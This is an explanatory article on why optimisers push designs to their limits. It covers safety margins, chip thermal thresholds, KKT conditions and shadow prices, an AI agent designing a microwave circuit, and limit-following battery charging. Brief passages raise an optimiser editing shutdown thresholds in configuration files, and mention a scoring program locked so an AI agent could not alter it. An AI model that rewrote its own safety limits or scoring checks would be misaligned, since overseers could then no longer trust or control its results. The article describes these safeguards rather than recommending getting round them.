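# Why optimisers push against safety limits, and how designers respond

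## Optimisers, limits and safety margins

Optimisation is the search for the option that scores best on some measure. An optimiser is whatever carries out the search, such as an engineer redrawing a bracket to save weight, a program scheduling trains, or a controller charging a battery. Most of these searches have limits. The bracket must not break and the battery must not overheat, so engineers usually set the permitted load or temperature some way below the point where that would happen. This gap is called a safety margin. A bracket with spare strength weighs more than one without, so a search for the lightest bracket favours a smaller margin.

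### The parts of an optimisation problem

Suppose an engineer wants a computer processor to run as fast as possible without getting hotter than 95 °C. A higher supply voltage lets the transistors switch faster, so the chip can run at a higher clock speed and finish more calculations per second. But the chip also draws more power, nearly all of which becomes heat.

The *objective* is the number the optimiser tries to maximise or minimise, here calculations per second. The *decision variables* are the quantities it can set, here voltage and clock speed. A *constraint*, or limit, is a condition that a solution must meet, such as "temperature at most 95 °C", and the *feasible set* contains all the options that meet every constraint. *Headroom*, or slack, is the distance between a quantity's current value and its limit, so a chip at 80 °C has 15 °C of headroom. When a setting brings the chip to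 exactly 95 °C, no headroom is left and the constraint is *active*.

The textbook *Engineering Design Optimization* (2022) describes the solver as minimising an objective f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0, where x stands for the decision variables. For the processor, f is the negative of the speed and g is the temperature in °C minus 95, so g is −15 at 80 °C and zero at the limit. Removing a constraint that is inactive at the best solution would leave that solution unchanged, so only the active constraints shape the result.

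A limit constrains a solver only if someone has written it into the problem. The textbook describes a program that minimises the weight of a structure with no lower bound on thickness. The program arrives at negative thicknesses because the formula assigns them negative weights. The book warns more generally that "the optimizer tends to exploit any weaknesses you might have in your formulation".

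Designers can express a limit as a hard constraint or as a penalty. With a limit of 95 °C, a hard constraint rules out any setting that reaches 96 °C, however fast it is. A penalty only lowers that setting's score, so the highest-scoring option may still exceed the limit. Suppose that each extra degree adds one point of speed, and that above 95 °C the designer deducts (μ/2)(T − 95)² points, where T is the temperature and μ sets how severe the penalty is. Just above the limit, the deduction grows more slowly than the speed gain, so the score keeps rising until the excess reaches 1/μ degrees. The best-scoring temperature is therefore 97 °C when μ is 0.5 and 95.1 °C when μ is 10.

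No finite μ brings the excess to zero. The same textbook's chapter *Constrained Gradient-Based Optimization* explains that penalties applied only after a solution breaks the limit generally produce solutions that slightly exceed it. The chapter also describes an alternative penalty that rises steeply as the solution approaches the limit from the permitted side. This keeps the search within the limit but reduces performance somewhat.

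Optimisation software may allow small violations of even a hard constraint. By default, HyperStudy, a commercial optimisation program, counts a constraint as met when the value is within a small percentage of its bound, according to Altair's *Constraints*. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, 95.9 °C would satisfy an upper limit of 95 °C. The user can require strict enforcement, but the solver may then need more steps to finish.

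### Several limits on one temperature

Real devices seldom have a single temperature limit. Metis, Axelera AI's chip for running neural networks, has several. The company's *Thermal & Power Management* documents the chip's automatic responses, and its *Axelera Embedded 110m Thermal Design Guide* (2026), written for a card that carries the same chip, adds the recommended and absolute maximum temperatures. All the figures refer to the silicon, which runs hotter than the surrounding air.

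| Temperature | Kind of limit | What happens on Metis | Can the user change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 95 °C | Normal range, ending at the operating limit | The chip runs freely; 95 °C is the recommended maximum | It is advice, which the user can ignore |
| 95 °C | Alarm | The system writes a log entry | Yes, until the next restart |
| 105 °C | Automatic slowdown | The main arithmetic unit drops to 1% utilisation | No |
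| 110 °C | Further slowdown | The clock falls by 100 MHz each second, to no less than 200 MHz | No |
| 120 °C | Trip (automatic shutdown) | The board cuts all power, and only a full power cycle restores it | No |
| 125 °C | Absolute maximum rating | The manufacturer rates the chip no higher | No |
| No single figure | Point of damage | Depends on the individual chip and on how long it stays hot | No |

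Axelera AI lists the threshold in the alarm row as fixed, but also documents a command that changes it, with 85 °C as the example. Users can also set a slowdown, but its default threshold is 200 °C, far above the shutdown temperature, so the slowdown never takes effect unless somebody lowers that threshold. The decision variables are the ordinary speed controls in Axelera AI's *axdevice*, the manual for the chip's configuration tool: six clock speeds from 100 to 800 MHz, and a cap on the arithmetic unit's utilisation from 1 to 100 per cent.

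These limits serve different purposes. Axelera AI recommends a maximum of 95 °C "to guarantee operating lifetime", so an hour at 100 °C would not necessarily break anything, but it would take the chip outside the conditions for that guarantee. The shutdown at 120 °C protects the chip from destruction. By default, nothing slows the chip between 95 °C and 105 °C, so a search that scored settings by speed alone could exceed the recommended maximum and settle just below the temperature at which slowing starts.

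A chip can also lose its thermal headroom without any change to its settings. In the design guide, the chip's estimated temperature is the air temperature plus its power in watts multiplied by a thermal resistance, which is about 3.84 °C per watt for the company's fan-cooled heatsink in a closed case. At 6.5 W, the chip runs 25 °C hotter than the air. In a 25 °C room it runs at 50 °C, which is 45 °C below the recommended maximum. If the air reaches 70 °C, the top of the permitted range, the chip reaches that maximum of 95 °C.

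Much of the gap between one limit and the next allows for delays in responding. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, gives an example in *Operational Limits and Conditions and Operating Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants* (2022), using the temperature of the metal cladding around a reactor's fuel, which operators infer from the temperature of the coolant. The alarm is set far enough above the normal range that routine fluctuations rarely trigger it. The operating limit is higher, with a gap that allows for the time staff take to respond. The setting at which the safety system acts automatically is higher still, and the safety limit is above that because the temperature keeps rising for a while before the system takes effect. A reactor that heats twice as fast needs twice the gap to cover the same delay.

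In the reactor example, the alarm goes off below the operating limit, but on Metis the two are set to the same level by default, so the log entry appears only once the chip has reached its recommended maximum.

Manufacturers also differ on who can change a limit. NVIDIA's *MetroX-3 XC TQ8400 User Manual* describes a networking device whose owner can set the firmware's shutdown temperature anywhere from 50 to 110 °C, but whose processor has an internal trip that no software can alter. Synaptics' *CPU Thermal Protection on Astra Machina* describes a small computer that slows down above 105 °C and shuts down above 110 °C. Both thresholds are in configuration files that developers compile into the system software. An optimiser that could edit those files could treat the shutdown temperature as another decision variable.

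### What a safety margin is for

Headroom is the distance from a system's current state to its permitted limit, and the safety margin is the distance from that limit to the point where harm begins. A Metis chip at 80 °C, for example, has 15 °C of headroom below its recommended maximum. An optimiser can use all the headroom without breaking a rule, which leaves only the safety margin to protect against everything that the people who set the limit could not know or control.

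Some of that is variation between parts. *Building Reliable Arithmetic Multipliers Under NBTI Aging and Process Variations* (2026) explains that no two transistors are quite alike, because the steps that print and etch them are imperfect. They differ in threshold voltage, the voltage at which a transistor switches on. Those that start with a higher threshold may also age faster, so the differences can widen over the years until some signals arrive late and the circuit makes errors. A limit that suits an average new chip may therefore be wrong for a poor one after five years of use. The IAEA likewise advises nuclear plant operators to review their limits periodically and revise them for ageing, even if nobody has modified the plant.

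Measurement adds its own error. Metis has five internal temperature sensors and reports the highest reading, but a spot between two sensors can be hotter than either.

Safety margins also allow for unusual loads. When many circuits on a chip switch at once, the supply voltage can dip briefly, which slows the transistors. Engineers call this dip a droop, and chip designers allow for it with a guard band of spare voltage or time. According to *Experimental Verification of Fast Voltage Droop Correction Circuits* (Srinivas, Jones and colleagues, 2026), designers have been shrinking guard bands to save energy, and droops have become a key limit on clock speed as a result.

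Aircraft face the same problem with gusts. US rules generally require an airframe to withstand 1.5 times its limit load, the largest load its designers plan for in service. This ratio is called a *safety factor*. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by the NASA engineers Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, lists flights that exceeded the limit load. In 1985, a Boeing 747 dived about 30,000 feet, with forces of up to five times gravity, and landed. In 1966, a Boeing 707 broke up near Gotemba, Japan, after meeting a gust far above its design limit.

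Sources disagree about whether a safety factor covers errors in the model. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in the encyclopedia article *Safety Factors*, lists five things that safety factors compensate for: higher loads than foreseen, worse materials than foreseen, an imperfect theory of how the thing fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Zipay and colleagues reject much of that list for the aircraft factor of 1.5. They say it covers loads above the limit, the bending those loads cause, and parts that are thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. They say it does not cover mistakes in the analysis, poor design, weak material or misdrilled holes. If the spare strength happens to save a badly built part, they call it "merely a serendipitous occurrence".

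The two accounts are compatible because they differ in scope. Hansson describes engineering in general, while the NASA engineers describe one factor in an industry that deals with weak material separately, through statistical strength values, and with bad workmanship through inspection. The difference still matters in practice. Anyone who means to use part of a margin has to know what it was covering, because two people who each assume that it covers their own errors can both use up the same margin.

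Where engineers have good data on loads and materials, they can estimate the probability of failure and use it to calculate how large a margin should be. Doorn and Hansson, in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, regard such calculations as a complement to safety factors rather than a replacement, because uncertainty limits the calculations in most applications. For example, engineers cannot include a failure rate for a type of failure they don't know about.

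A safety margin can also be too large. Hansson gives the example of a tree whose thick trunk helps it survive storms, but which can lose the competition for light to neighbours that grow taller and thinner. Similarly, *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* (2026) describes how the usual timing tools for chips add a worst-case allowance for ageing and variation, which takes away much of the speed that designers hoped to recover. AVATAR, the tool it presents, estimates each transistor's ageing from the work the chip does and removes the part of the allowance that this estimate makes unnecessary. Reducing a margin because someone has learned more about the chip differs from reducing it because a faster setting scored better, even if the resulting voltage is the same.

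### Kinds of optimiser

Six kinds of optimiser matter here, and they differ in how they search and in how much they can take into account beyond the score.

- A human designer proposes a design, tests or calculates how it performs, and revises it by judgement, including judgement about things that no specification mentions.
- A numerical solver takes a formal objective and constraints and changes the decision variables until it can find no better permitted option nearby.
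- A feedback controller measures a quantity over and over and adjusts its output to hold that quantity at a target, as the power limiter on some Metis boards does about 200 times a second.
- In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more.
- Bayesian optimisation suits slow or costly experiments: it fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the next trial where the model predicts a good score or is very unsure.
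- An AI agent built on a language model, a program trained to predict and produce text, works through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor, and can run a test, read the score and try again.

Unlike the others in the list, a simple feedback controller does not search for anything. It is included because engineers often choose a limit as its target, and it then holds the system at that limit.

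The structural engineer A. N. Beal compared the reduction of safety factors in building codes to "tiptoeing towards the edge of an overgrown cliff". The first reductions are safe, but nobody knows exactly how far they can go, and many years may pass before the buildings carry their full loads and show whether somebody has gone too far. A code committee can at least stop and argue before each reduction, whereas a solver may make thousands of changes to a design in an afternoon, each in whatever direction improves the score, even if that reduces the safety margin.

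## Why the best permitted solution usually lies on a limit

A bracket gets lighter as its walls get thinner, and a processor gets faster as its voltage rises. In problems like these, the score keeps improving until the design reaches a limit, so a design that stops short of the limit cannot be the best.

### The basic argument

Suppose that, from any option with headroom, a small move towards a limit improves the objective.

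1. Take any permitted option that has headroom on every limit.
2. Because it has headroom, a small enough move towards the limit breaks no rule.
3. That move improves the objective.
4. The original option was therefore not the best.

These steps rule out every option that has headroom on all its limits. The best option, if there is one, must lie on at least one limit, though it may be far from the others.

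Some problems have no best solution. The textbook section *Geometric optimality* gives conditions that guarantee one, including that the feasible set contains its boundary. A rule of "below 95 °C" fails this condition, because 94.99 °C is better than 94.9 °C, 94.999 °C is better still, and so on. In practice a solver would stop at one of these values, with almost no headroom left. The failure is more serious when nothing limits the improving direction, as with the program that arrived at negative thicknesses.

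With many decision variables, a small step lowers a smooth objective whenever its direction is within 90 degrees of the steepest way down, according to the same textbook section. At the best permitted point, every such step must therefore cross a limit. A point inside all the limits allows small steps in every direction, so it can be the best only if the objective is level there. Otherwise, the best permitted point is on a limit.

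### A processor with two limits

For example, an invented processor has a clock speed of f = 4(V − 0.5) GHz, where V is the supply voltage, so raising the voltage always raises the speed. It draws P = 25·V²·f watts, and its temperature is T = 30 + 0.5·P °C, so each watt heats it by half a degree above the 30 °C air. The voltage must be at most 1.30 V and the temperature at most 95 °C.

At 1.20 V the chip runs at 2.8 GHz and 80 °C, below both limits, so a higher voltage would be permitted and faster. At 1.30 V it would reach 97.6 °C, which is too hot. The fastest permitted setting is about 1.286 V, where the chip runs at 3.14 GHz and is exactly at the 95 °C temperature limit.

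Now suppose the designer fits a better cooler, which cuts the heating to 0.4 °C per watt. At the old voltage the chip would run at 82 °C, 13 °C below the temperature limit. An optimiser that maximises speed would raise the voltage again until it reached the voltage limit, at 3.2 GHz and 84 °C, using only 2 of the 13 degrees. If the designer also raised the voltage limit to 1.40 V, the optimiser would settle at 1.368 V and 3.47 GHz, and the chip would be back at 95 °C.

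A better cooler therefore makes this chip faster. It lowers the chip's temperature only to the extent that some other limit holds the speed down. A designer who wants the chip to run at a lower temperature has to lower the temperature limit or change the objective.

### Linear problems and corners

In a *linear programme*, the objective and all the limits are straight-line functions of the decision variables. Suppose a data centre divides its power between two groups of machines. Each kilowatt does 5 units of work in group A and 4 in group B. The building can supply 100 kW in total. The cooling system has 150 units of capacity, and each kilowatt uses 2 units in group A and 1 in group B.

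If group A runs alone, cooling limits it to 75 kW, and it does 375 units of work. Group B alone can use all 100 kW and does 400 units. The best split is 50 kW each, which does 450 units and uses all the available power and cooling. On a graph of the two power levels, this split is a corner of the feasible set, where the two limits cross.

A linear objective has a best solution at a corner of the feasible set because it changes at a constant rate in any given direction. From a point inside the set, the search can keep improving the score until it reaches an edge. Along the edge, the score either rises steadily in one direction or stays the same, so continuing that way to the corner never lowers it. *Activity Analysis* (Williams and Cagan, 1994) points out that the *simplex method*, a standard way to solve linear programmes, uses this fact by examining only the corners.

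Several solutions can tie for best. If both groups did 4 units of work per kilowatt, every split from 50 kW each to all 100 kW for group B would yield 400 units. Some of those splits leave cooling to spare, but all use the full power supply.

### The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions

Curved problems need a more general test. Kuhn and Tucker published one in 1951, and for some time it was named after only them. According to Cottle (2012), William Karush had produced the same result in a 1939 master's thesis at the University of Chicago, and the test is now called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions.

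Write J(x) for the number to minimise, since f now stands for clock speed, and write each limit as gᵢ(x) ≤ 0. Each limit also gets a number λᵢ, called its *multiplier*. At the best permitted point, provided that the limits are well behaved there, multipliers exist that satisfy four conditions:

- **Feasibility:** gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every limit.
- **Sign:** λᵢ ≥ 0 for every limit.
- **Complementary slackness:** λᵢ·gᵢ(x) = 0 for every limit, so a limit with headroom has a multiplier of zero.
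- **Balance:** ∇J(x) + Σ λᵢ∇gᵢ(x) = 0, where ∇ stands for the slope in each direction.

The balance condition is the earlier argument written in algebra. Any small move that would improve the objective also pushes against an active limit. If no limit is active, all the multipliers are zero and the objective must be flat at the solution.

In the processor with its original cooler, speed rises by 4 GHz per volt and, near the solution, temperature rises by about 184 °C per volt. The balance condition becomes 4 = 184·λ(temperature) + λ(voltage). The voltage is below its limit, so its multiplier is zero, and the temperature multiplier is 4/184, or about 0.022 GHz per degree.

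A point can pass the KKT test without being the best solution. *Geometric optimality* gives an example with a curved constraint where four points meet the slope condition: the global minimum, a worse local minimum and two maxima. If the objective is bowl-shaped and the feasible set has no dents or holes (both are called *convex*), any point that passes the test is a global minimum.

### Shadow prices

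A multiplier is also called a *shadow price*, because it measures how much the best attainable objective improves when its limit is relaxed by one unit. For the processor, the multiplier is 0.022 GHz per degree, so raising the temperature limit from 95 to 96 °C adds about 22 MHz. Kuhn and Tucker interpreted multipliers as prices in an economic setting where the constraints measure unused balances of raw commodities. Complementary slackness then means that a commodity with some left over has a price of zero, because more of it would not improve the objective.

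| Cooler and voltage limit | Best speed | Temperature | Active limit | Gain from 1 °C more | Gain from 10 mV more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 °C/W, 1.30 V | 3.14 GHz | 95 °C | Temperature | 22 MHz | 0 |
| 0.4 °C/W, 1.30 V | 3.20 GHz | 84 °C | Voltage | 0 | 40 MHz |
| 0.4 °C/W, 1.40 V | 3.47 GHz | 95 °C | Temperature | 24 MHz | 0 |

These rates of gain hold only for small changes. With the original cooler, raising the temperature limit to 97.6 °C gains 56 MHz. Raising it further gains nothing, because the voltage limit then becomes the constraint.

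Shadow prices also depend on what else is scarce. In the data centre, an extra kilowatt of power adds only 3 units of work, although group A could do 5 units with a kilowatt. Cooling capacity is already fully used, so the best response is to take 1 kW from group A and give group B 2 kW more, which loses 5 units and gains 8.

By the same figures, lowering the processor's temperature limit from 95 to 90 °C would slow it by about 112 MHz, or 3.5 per cent. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to the chip above 95 °C, which the shadow price does not measure.

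### The monotonicity principle

Before calculating anything, engineers can often tell which limits will be active. The mechanical engineers Papalambros and Wilde developed *monotonicity analysis* for this in the 1970s. A function is monotonic in a variable if it only rises, or only falls, as that variable increases. *Design Optimized*, the website for their textbook, says that design problems often have their best solutions on a boundary because their objectives are monotonic.

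Williams and Cagan state two rules that follow from the KKT conditions. If the objective is monotonic in a variable, at least one active limit must stop that variable from moving in the improving direction. If a variable does not appear in the objective, active limits either hold it from both sides or do not hold it at all.

Their example is a hydraulic cylinder, which Wilde had used in 1975. The designer wants the lightest cylinder that can deliver a required force, and measures weight by the inside diameter plus twice the wall thickness. The wall has a minimum thickness, and the fluid pressure and wall stress each have a maximum.

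A narrower cylinder is lighter, and only the force requirement stops the diameter from shrinking. Thinner walls are lighter too, so the lightest design must be at either the minimum thickness or the maximum stress. Pressure doesn't affect weight directly, but higher pressure lets a narrower cylinder produce the required force. The force requirement therefore sets a lower limit on pressure, and either the maximum pressure or the maximum stress must set the upper limit.

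This leaves two possibilities. Either the force and stress limits are active, or the stress is below its limit and the force, thickness and pressure limits are all active. Williams and Cagan tried a force of 1,000 pounds, a minimum thickness of 0.05 inches, a maximum pressure of 1,000 pounds per square inch (psi) and a maximum stress of 30,000 psi. No permitted design fitted the first possibility, so the second gave the answer. The cylinder has an inside diameter of about 1.13 inches and a wall stress of about 11,300 psi, well under the maximum.

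So the stress here is well below the limit that guards against bursting, while the pressure is at its maximum even though it is not part of the objective. A designer who checked only the quantities in the objective would miss this.

In this solution, the active limits fix every dimension. Papalambros, in *Remarks on Sufficiency of Constraint-Bound Solutions in Optimal Design*, calls such designs *constraint-bound* and notes that designers typically learn little about trade-offs from models that lead to them. A constraint-bound design is the equivalent of a corner in a linear programme, but with curved limits.

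The rules also help designers find mistakes. If changing a variable in one direction improves the objective and no limit blocks it, the designer has probably left something out. *Design Optimized* calls this the easiest and most common mistake in setting up such problems. The website also warns that the rules assume a best solution exists, which can be hard to prove.

### A microwave device designed by an AI agent

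A recent laboratory project also ended on a limit. In *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to design a copper circuit that delivers microwaves to a flake of boron nitride. Defects in the flake can sense magnetic fields, and the experiment needs a strong microwave field that rotates in a chosen direction.

The objective was the average strength of the rotating field at the flake, per square root of the available amplifier power. A physics simulator calculated it for both directions of rotation, and the weaker result counted. The researchers fixed the scoring program in advance so that the agent could not change it. They also set four pass/fail checks:

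- Copper traces and the gaps between them had to be at least 100 µm wide, the narrowest that the laboratory's milling machine could cut.
- The circuit had to fit within 50.8 mm, because of the sample stage.
- No metal could block the optical window above the flake.
- A single 16 W amplifier had to drive the device.

Two other requirements covered the purity of the rotation and the electrical match to the cable. The agent could choose the circuit's layout, base material and all the copper dimensions.

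The campaign ran 418 simulations of 313 distinct designs over six days. The winning design is a copper cross whose four arms meet at the flake, with traces exactly 100 µm wide. The cross measures 45 mm, which is below the permitted maximum of 50.8 mm. In simulation, its field is 2.7 times as strong as that of the best design from the agent's first sweep of board sizes.

For a given current, the field close to a flat conductor gets stronger as the conductor gets narrower, which probably explains why the search ended at the minimum width. Some simulated designs had features smaller than the milling limit, but the researchers did not allow any of these as the final design.

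By contrast, none of the 4,896 matching circuits that the campaign examined met the target for the electrical match. The four arms reflect 81 per cent of the microwave power that reaches them, so the final design includes an isolator, which keeps reflected power away from the amplifier. The objective already counted the lost power, so a poor match lowered a design's score without ruling it out.

These results come from simulation, and the researchers are still making and testing the device. The 100 µm limit is set by what a machine can cut, so a design that sits on it is not dangerous. At worst, a trace comes out badly and the laboratory has to mill another board. A temperature of exactly 95 °C is riskier, because a small error in the model or the sensor could mean the chip is already too hot.

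### When the best solution keeps some headroom

The basic argument assumes that moving towards a limit keeps improving the objective. If the objective peaks at a permitted point, the best solution can fall short of every limit. In another of Reed and colleagues' projects, an AI agent tuned a spectrometer that reads its signal as light, choosing how long to wait after each laser pulse before measuring. The best delay was 0.8 microseconds, within the range of 0.6 to 0.9 that the researchers had earlier found by hand.

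A search can also stop at an edge that is not a real limit. In the same project, the agent lengthened another setting, the spacing between radio pulses, from 6 to 15 milliseconds and then stopped. A later audit found that the score was still improving at the end of the range the agent had tested, so a longer spacing might have been better.

Changing the objective can move the solution away from a limit. Suppose the processor's designer wants to minimise the energy per calculation, and the rest of the computer draws a constant 20 W. Raising the voltage increases the energy the chip uses per calculation, but it also makes the chip faster, which spreads the constant 20 W over more calculations. The total energy per calculation is lowest at about 0.84 V and 1.38 GHz, where the chip is at only 42 °C. Without the constant 20 W, a lower voltage would always be better, so the best solution would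 be the lowest voltage at which the chip still works.

The textbook *Principles of Optimal Design* cautions that an "optimum" is the best design only within its model and the modeller's judgement. In its example, where only the diameter of a rotating shaft can change, a designer who wants a light shaft will choose the thinnest permitted, while one who wants a rigid shaft will choose the thickest.

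Headroom can also remain because the settings come in steps. If the processor's voltage could change only in steps of 0.025 V, the best permitted setting with the original cooler would be 1.275 V. The chip would run at 93 °C, and the next step up would take it past the 95 °C limit. Finer steps would allow a setting that uses most of the remaining two degrees.

Finally, the objective can include a penalty for wear or risk. Suppose the designer subtracts 25 MHz from the processor's score for each degree of temperature. When the chip is cool, an extra degree adds more than 25 MHz of speed, but the gain shrinks as the chip heats up. It falls to 25 MHz at about 82 °C, so with the original cooler the optimiser stops there, 13 °C below the limit. With a penalty of 20 MHz per degree, the optimiser would still go all the way to the limit, because even at 95 °C the last degree adds about 22 MHz.

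## Control that follows one limit after another: fast battery charging

A battery charger has to set the current at every moment of the charge, whereas the processor in the previous section needed only one best setting. Each current affects the later ones, because current that flows now leaves the cell fuller, warmer and closer to its voltage limit. The solution is therefore a schedule, which can run at different limits at different times.

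### Pontryagin's maximum principle

The standard tool for such problems is the *maximum principle*, which the Russian mathematician Lev Pontryagin and his students formulated in 1956. It breaks the choice of a whole schedule into a separate choice at each moment.

The *state*, x, is everything about the system now that affects its future, such as a cell's charge and temperature. The *input*, u, is what the controller sets, such as the current. Each part of the state also has a price, p, called its *costate*: how much the final result would improve if that part of the state were one unit larger now. The principle combines the immediate gain with the value of the change in the state in one number, the *Hamiltonian*:

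H = r(x) + p·[a(x) + b(x)u]

Here r(x) is the rate at which the system is currently scoring. The term in brackets is the rate at which the state is changing, where a(x) is the rate of change without any input and b(x)u is what the input adds. At every moment, an optimal schedule uses the permitted input that makes H largest.

In this formula u appears only once, multiplied by p·b(x), so a graph of H against u is a straight line, and its highest point is at one end of the permitted range. The best input is the maximum when p·b(x), the *switching function*, is positive and the minimum when it is negative. Engineers call a schedule that uses only these extremes *bang-bang control*.

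For example, a cart must travel 100 metres and stop as quickly as possible, and it can speed up or slow down by at most 2 metres per second each second. The fastest schedule is to accelerate fully for 50 metres and then brake fully for the other 50, which takes about 14 seconds. With half the acceleration and braking, the trip would take 20 seconds. Extra speed helps in the first half but would make the cart overshoot in the second, so the switching function changes sign at the halfway point.

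If the switching function stays at zero for a while, H is the same for every input, so the formula doesn't determine the best one, which may lie between the extremes.

Limits on the state, such as temperature, change the pattern. Once a cell reaches its maximum temperature, the charger can use only currents that do not heat it further, and the best of these often holds the temperature at the limit. In *Bang-Ride Optimal Control*, Shi, Sass and colleagues (2025) call a schedule *bang-ride* if some constraint is active at almost every moment. At those moments, the schedule either uses an extreme input (the "bang") or holds some other quantity at its limit (the "ride").

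### How the active limit changes during a charge

The most common way to charge lithium-ion batteries in industry is constant-current constant-voltage (CC-CV) charging, according to *Data-Enabled Predictive Control for Fast Charging of Lithium-Ion Batteries with Constraint Handling* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022). The charger applies a constant current until the cell reaches a set voltage. It then holds that voltage while the current falls, and stops when the current drops below a threshold.

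The voltage at a cell's terminals is its resting voltage plus the current multiplied by its internal resistance. The resting voltage rises as the cell charges, so once the terminal voltage reaches its limit, the current has to fall. The table shows an invented cell with a resistance of 0.05 ohms, a maximum current of 6 A and a voltage limit of 4.2 V.

| Resting voltage | Largest permitted current | Voltage at the terminals | Active limit |
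|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 V | 6 A | 4.0 V | Current |
| 3.9 V | 6 A | 4.2 V | Current and voltage |
| 4.0 V | 4 A | 4.2 V | Voltage |
| 4.1 V | 2 A | 4.2 V | Voltage |

In the first row, the cell is 0.2 V below its voltage limit, but the charger cannot use this margin because the current is already at its maximum. From the second row on, the cell is at its voltage limit.

Other limits can take over. If the cell reaches its maximum temperature, the charger has to reduce the current until the cell produces heat no faster than it loses it. Another limit guards against *lithium plating*, in which metallic lithium builds up on the negative electrode. *Constrained optimal control of monotone systems with applications to battery fast-charging* (Drummond, Courtier and colleagues, 2023) explains that plating ages the cell and can cause internal short circuits, which raise the risk of fire. The current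 at which plating starts depends on how much lithium is already at the electrode's surface, so the permitted current changes as the cell fills.

### When the largest permitted current is best

An algorithm called *hybrid simulation* builds a charging schedule directly from these limits:

1. Start at the maximum current and simulate the cell forward in time.
2. When the cell reaches another limit, choose the current that keeps it exactly there.
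3. If a different limit becomes active, follow that one. If only the current limit applies, use the maximum current.
4. Stop when the cell reaches the target charge.

This takes a single simulation. By contrast, Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that one program using gradient descent, a step-by-step search, would take 6 to 80 years on one desktop processor to solve detailed charging problems.

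Hybrid simulation is fast because it doesn't compare schedules. It relies on the assumption that the largest permitted input is always best, and Shi and colleagues give a simple example where that is wrong. Their example is abstract, but it works like two tanks filled at the same rate. The goal is to end with as much water as possible in the first tank. The inflow can be at most 1, and the inflow multiplied by the combined water level can be at most 4, so fuller tanks permit less inflow.

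The largest permitted inflow is best throughout if only the second tank leaks. Filling early is a mistake if only the first tank leaks, because the water in that tank drains away while the water in the second stays and restricts the inflow later. In this case, hybrid simulation ends with a level of 0.34 in the first tank. The optimal schedule keeps the inflow at its minimum of zero for part of the time, fills the tanks later and ends with 0.94. Both schedules are bang-ride, since zero inflow is also a limit.

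Batteries resemble the first case. The charge stays in the cell, while the uneven spread of lithium that pushes up the voltage fades if the current drops. Shi and colleagues turn this difference into conditions under which the largest permitted input satisfies the maximum principle. For a linear model whose objective depends on one part of the state, the main conditions are:

- More input raises every part of the state.
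- The part that counts towards the objective fades no faster than any other, and more slowly than the last part to push up an active limit.
- More input brings the system closer to whichever limit is active.

There are also technical conditions, including that the input jumps when the system reaches a new limit on its state. In a hybrid simulation, a battery model limited to 300 A and 4.5 V met the conditions, and the resulting schedule matched both CC-CV and the optimum that a solver found.

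A solution can satisfy the maximum principle or pass the KKT test without being optimal, so Shi and colleagues say only that a schedule meeting their conditions is likely to be optimal.

In *Optimal Fast Charging of All-Solid-State Batteries under Cathode Transport Constraints*, Bouchaara, Belfakir and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower problem, charging batteries with a solid electrolyte, where lithium moves slowly through the positive electrode. They limited the difference between the average lithium concentration in the electrode and the concentration at its surface. They proved that if lithium diffuses at a constant rate, every fastest schedule uses the maximum current until this difference reaches its limit, and then keeps it there if the cell has not yet reached its target.

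Their argument relies on the same fading effect. A pulse of current increases the concentration difference, which then shrinks, so an earlier pulse leaves less of a difference at any later time. If a schedule has spare current and room within the concentration limit, the charger can deliver some of the later charge sooner. In real electrodes, the diffusion rate can vary with concentration. When the authors simulated this, the schedule sometimes broke the limit and they had to correct it.

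In the first version of their paper, in January 2023, Drummond and colleagues argued that bang-ride control is optimal for a broad class of systems in which more input always raises the state. They found an error that autumn, and in the corrected paper they prove only that an optimal schedule cannot keep headroom on every limit from some moment until the end, because the charger could have added a little more current. The schedule may still have headroom on every limit for a while in the middle. The schedules they computed numerically seem to do this briefly when they switch from one limit to another.

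Drummond and colleagues also simulated a small cell limited to 4.5 V and to 8 degrees above its surroundings. Following these limits produced a CC-CV charge, which matched the optimum that an earlier study had estimated by a different method. This supports bang-ride control for this cell but does not restore the general claim.

### How much time a changing current saves

In *Optimizing diffusion-limited transport, with applications to electrochemical systems*, Mannattil and Mahadevan (2026) calculated the maximum gain from a bang-ride schedule when diffusion is the only obstacle. In one case, lithium ions deposit on an electrode as metal. The current uses up ions at the surface, and if diffusion cannot replace them quickly enough, the metal can grow in branches that short-circuit the cell. The schedule must therefore keep the ion concentration at the surface above a minimum.

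The best schedule holds the current at its maximum, j₀, until the surface concentration reaches its lower limit at time t\*. After that, the current is (2j₀/π)·arcsin√(t\*/t), where t is the time since the start. In the paper's one-hour example, j₀ is 4 milliamps per square centimetre, t\* is about 0.3 hours, and the current falls to about 1.5 milliamps per square centimetre by the end. The best constant current would be about 2.2 milliamps per square centimetre, because anything higher would break the limit before the hour ended. The changing current delivers about 21 per cent more charge than the constant one.

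The gain increases with the maximum current, but it can never exceed 27 per cent more charge in the same time, or a 38 per cent shorter charging time for the same amount of charge. With figures for a commercial battery, the best constant current took about 1.1 hours to reach the target. The two upper bounds come from a model that leaves out heat, ageing and the speed of the chemical reactions, any of which may limit a real charger first.

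### Following limits without a battery model

Hybrid simulation needs a model of the cell, and cells change as they age. Taghavian, Andersson and Johansson (2024), in *Model-free fast charging of lithium-ion batteries by online gradient descent*, replaced the model with measurements. Their controller compares the current, voltage and temperature with their limits, selects whichever is closest to its limit, and adjusts the current to bring it to that limit. It also tunes its own response as it runs.

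In one simulation, the active limit was first the current, then the voltage, then the temperature, and finally the voltage again. The researchers compared the model-free controller with schedules calculated from 1,000 models of the same cell whose parameters were off by up to 10 per cent. Some of those schedules broke the limits, and others charged the cell less well than they could have. The controller stayed close to the ideal schedule once the researchers had given temperature errors more weight, because temperature responds slowly.

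They also simulated a pack of 100 cells in series, where the same current passes through every cell. Different cells reached the voltage limit in turn, and later the 5-degree limit on temperature differences between cells took over. The cell with the least headroom determines the current for all the others, so one weak cell can slow the whole charge, as Drummond and colleagues point out.

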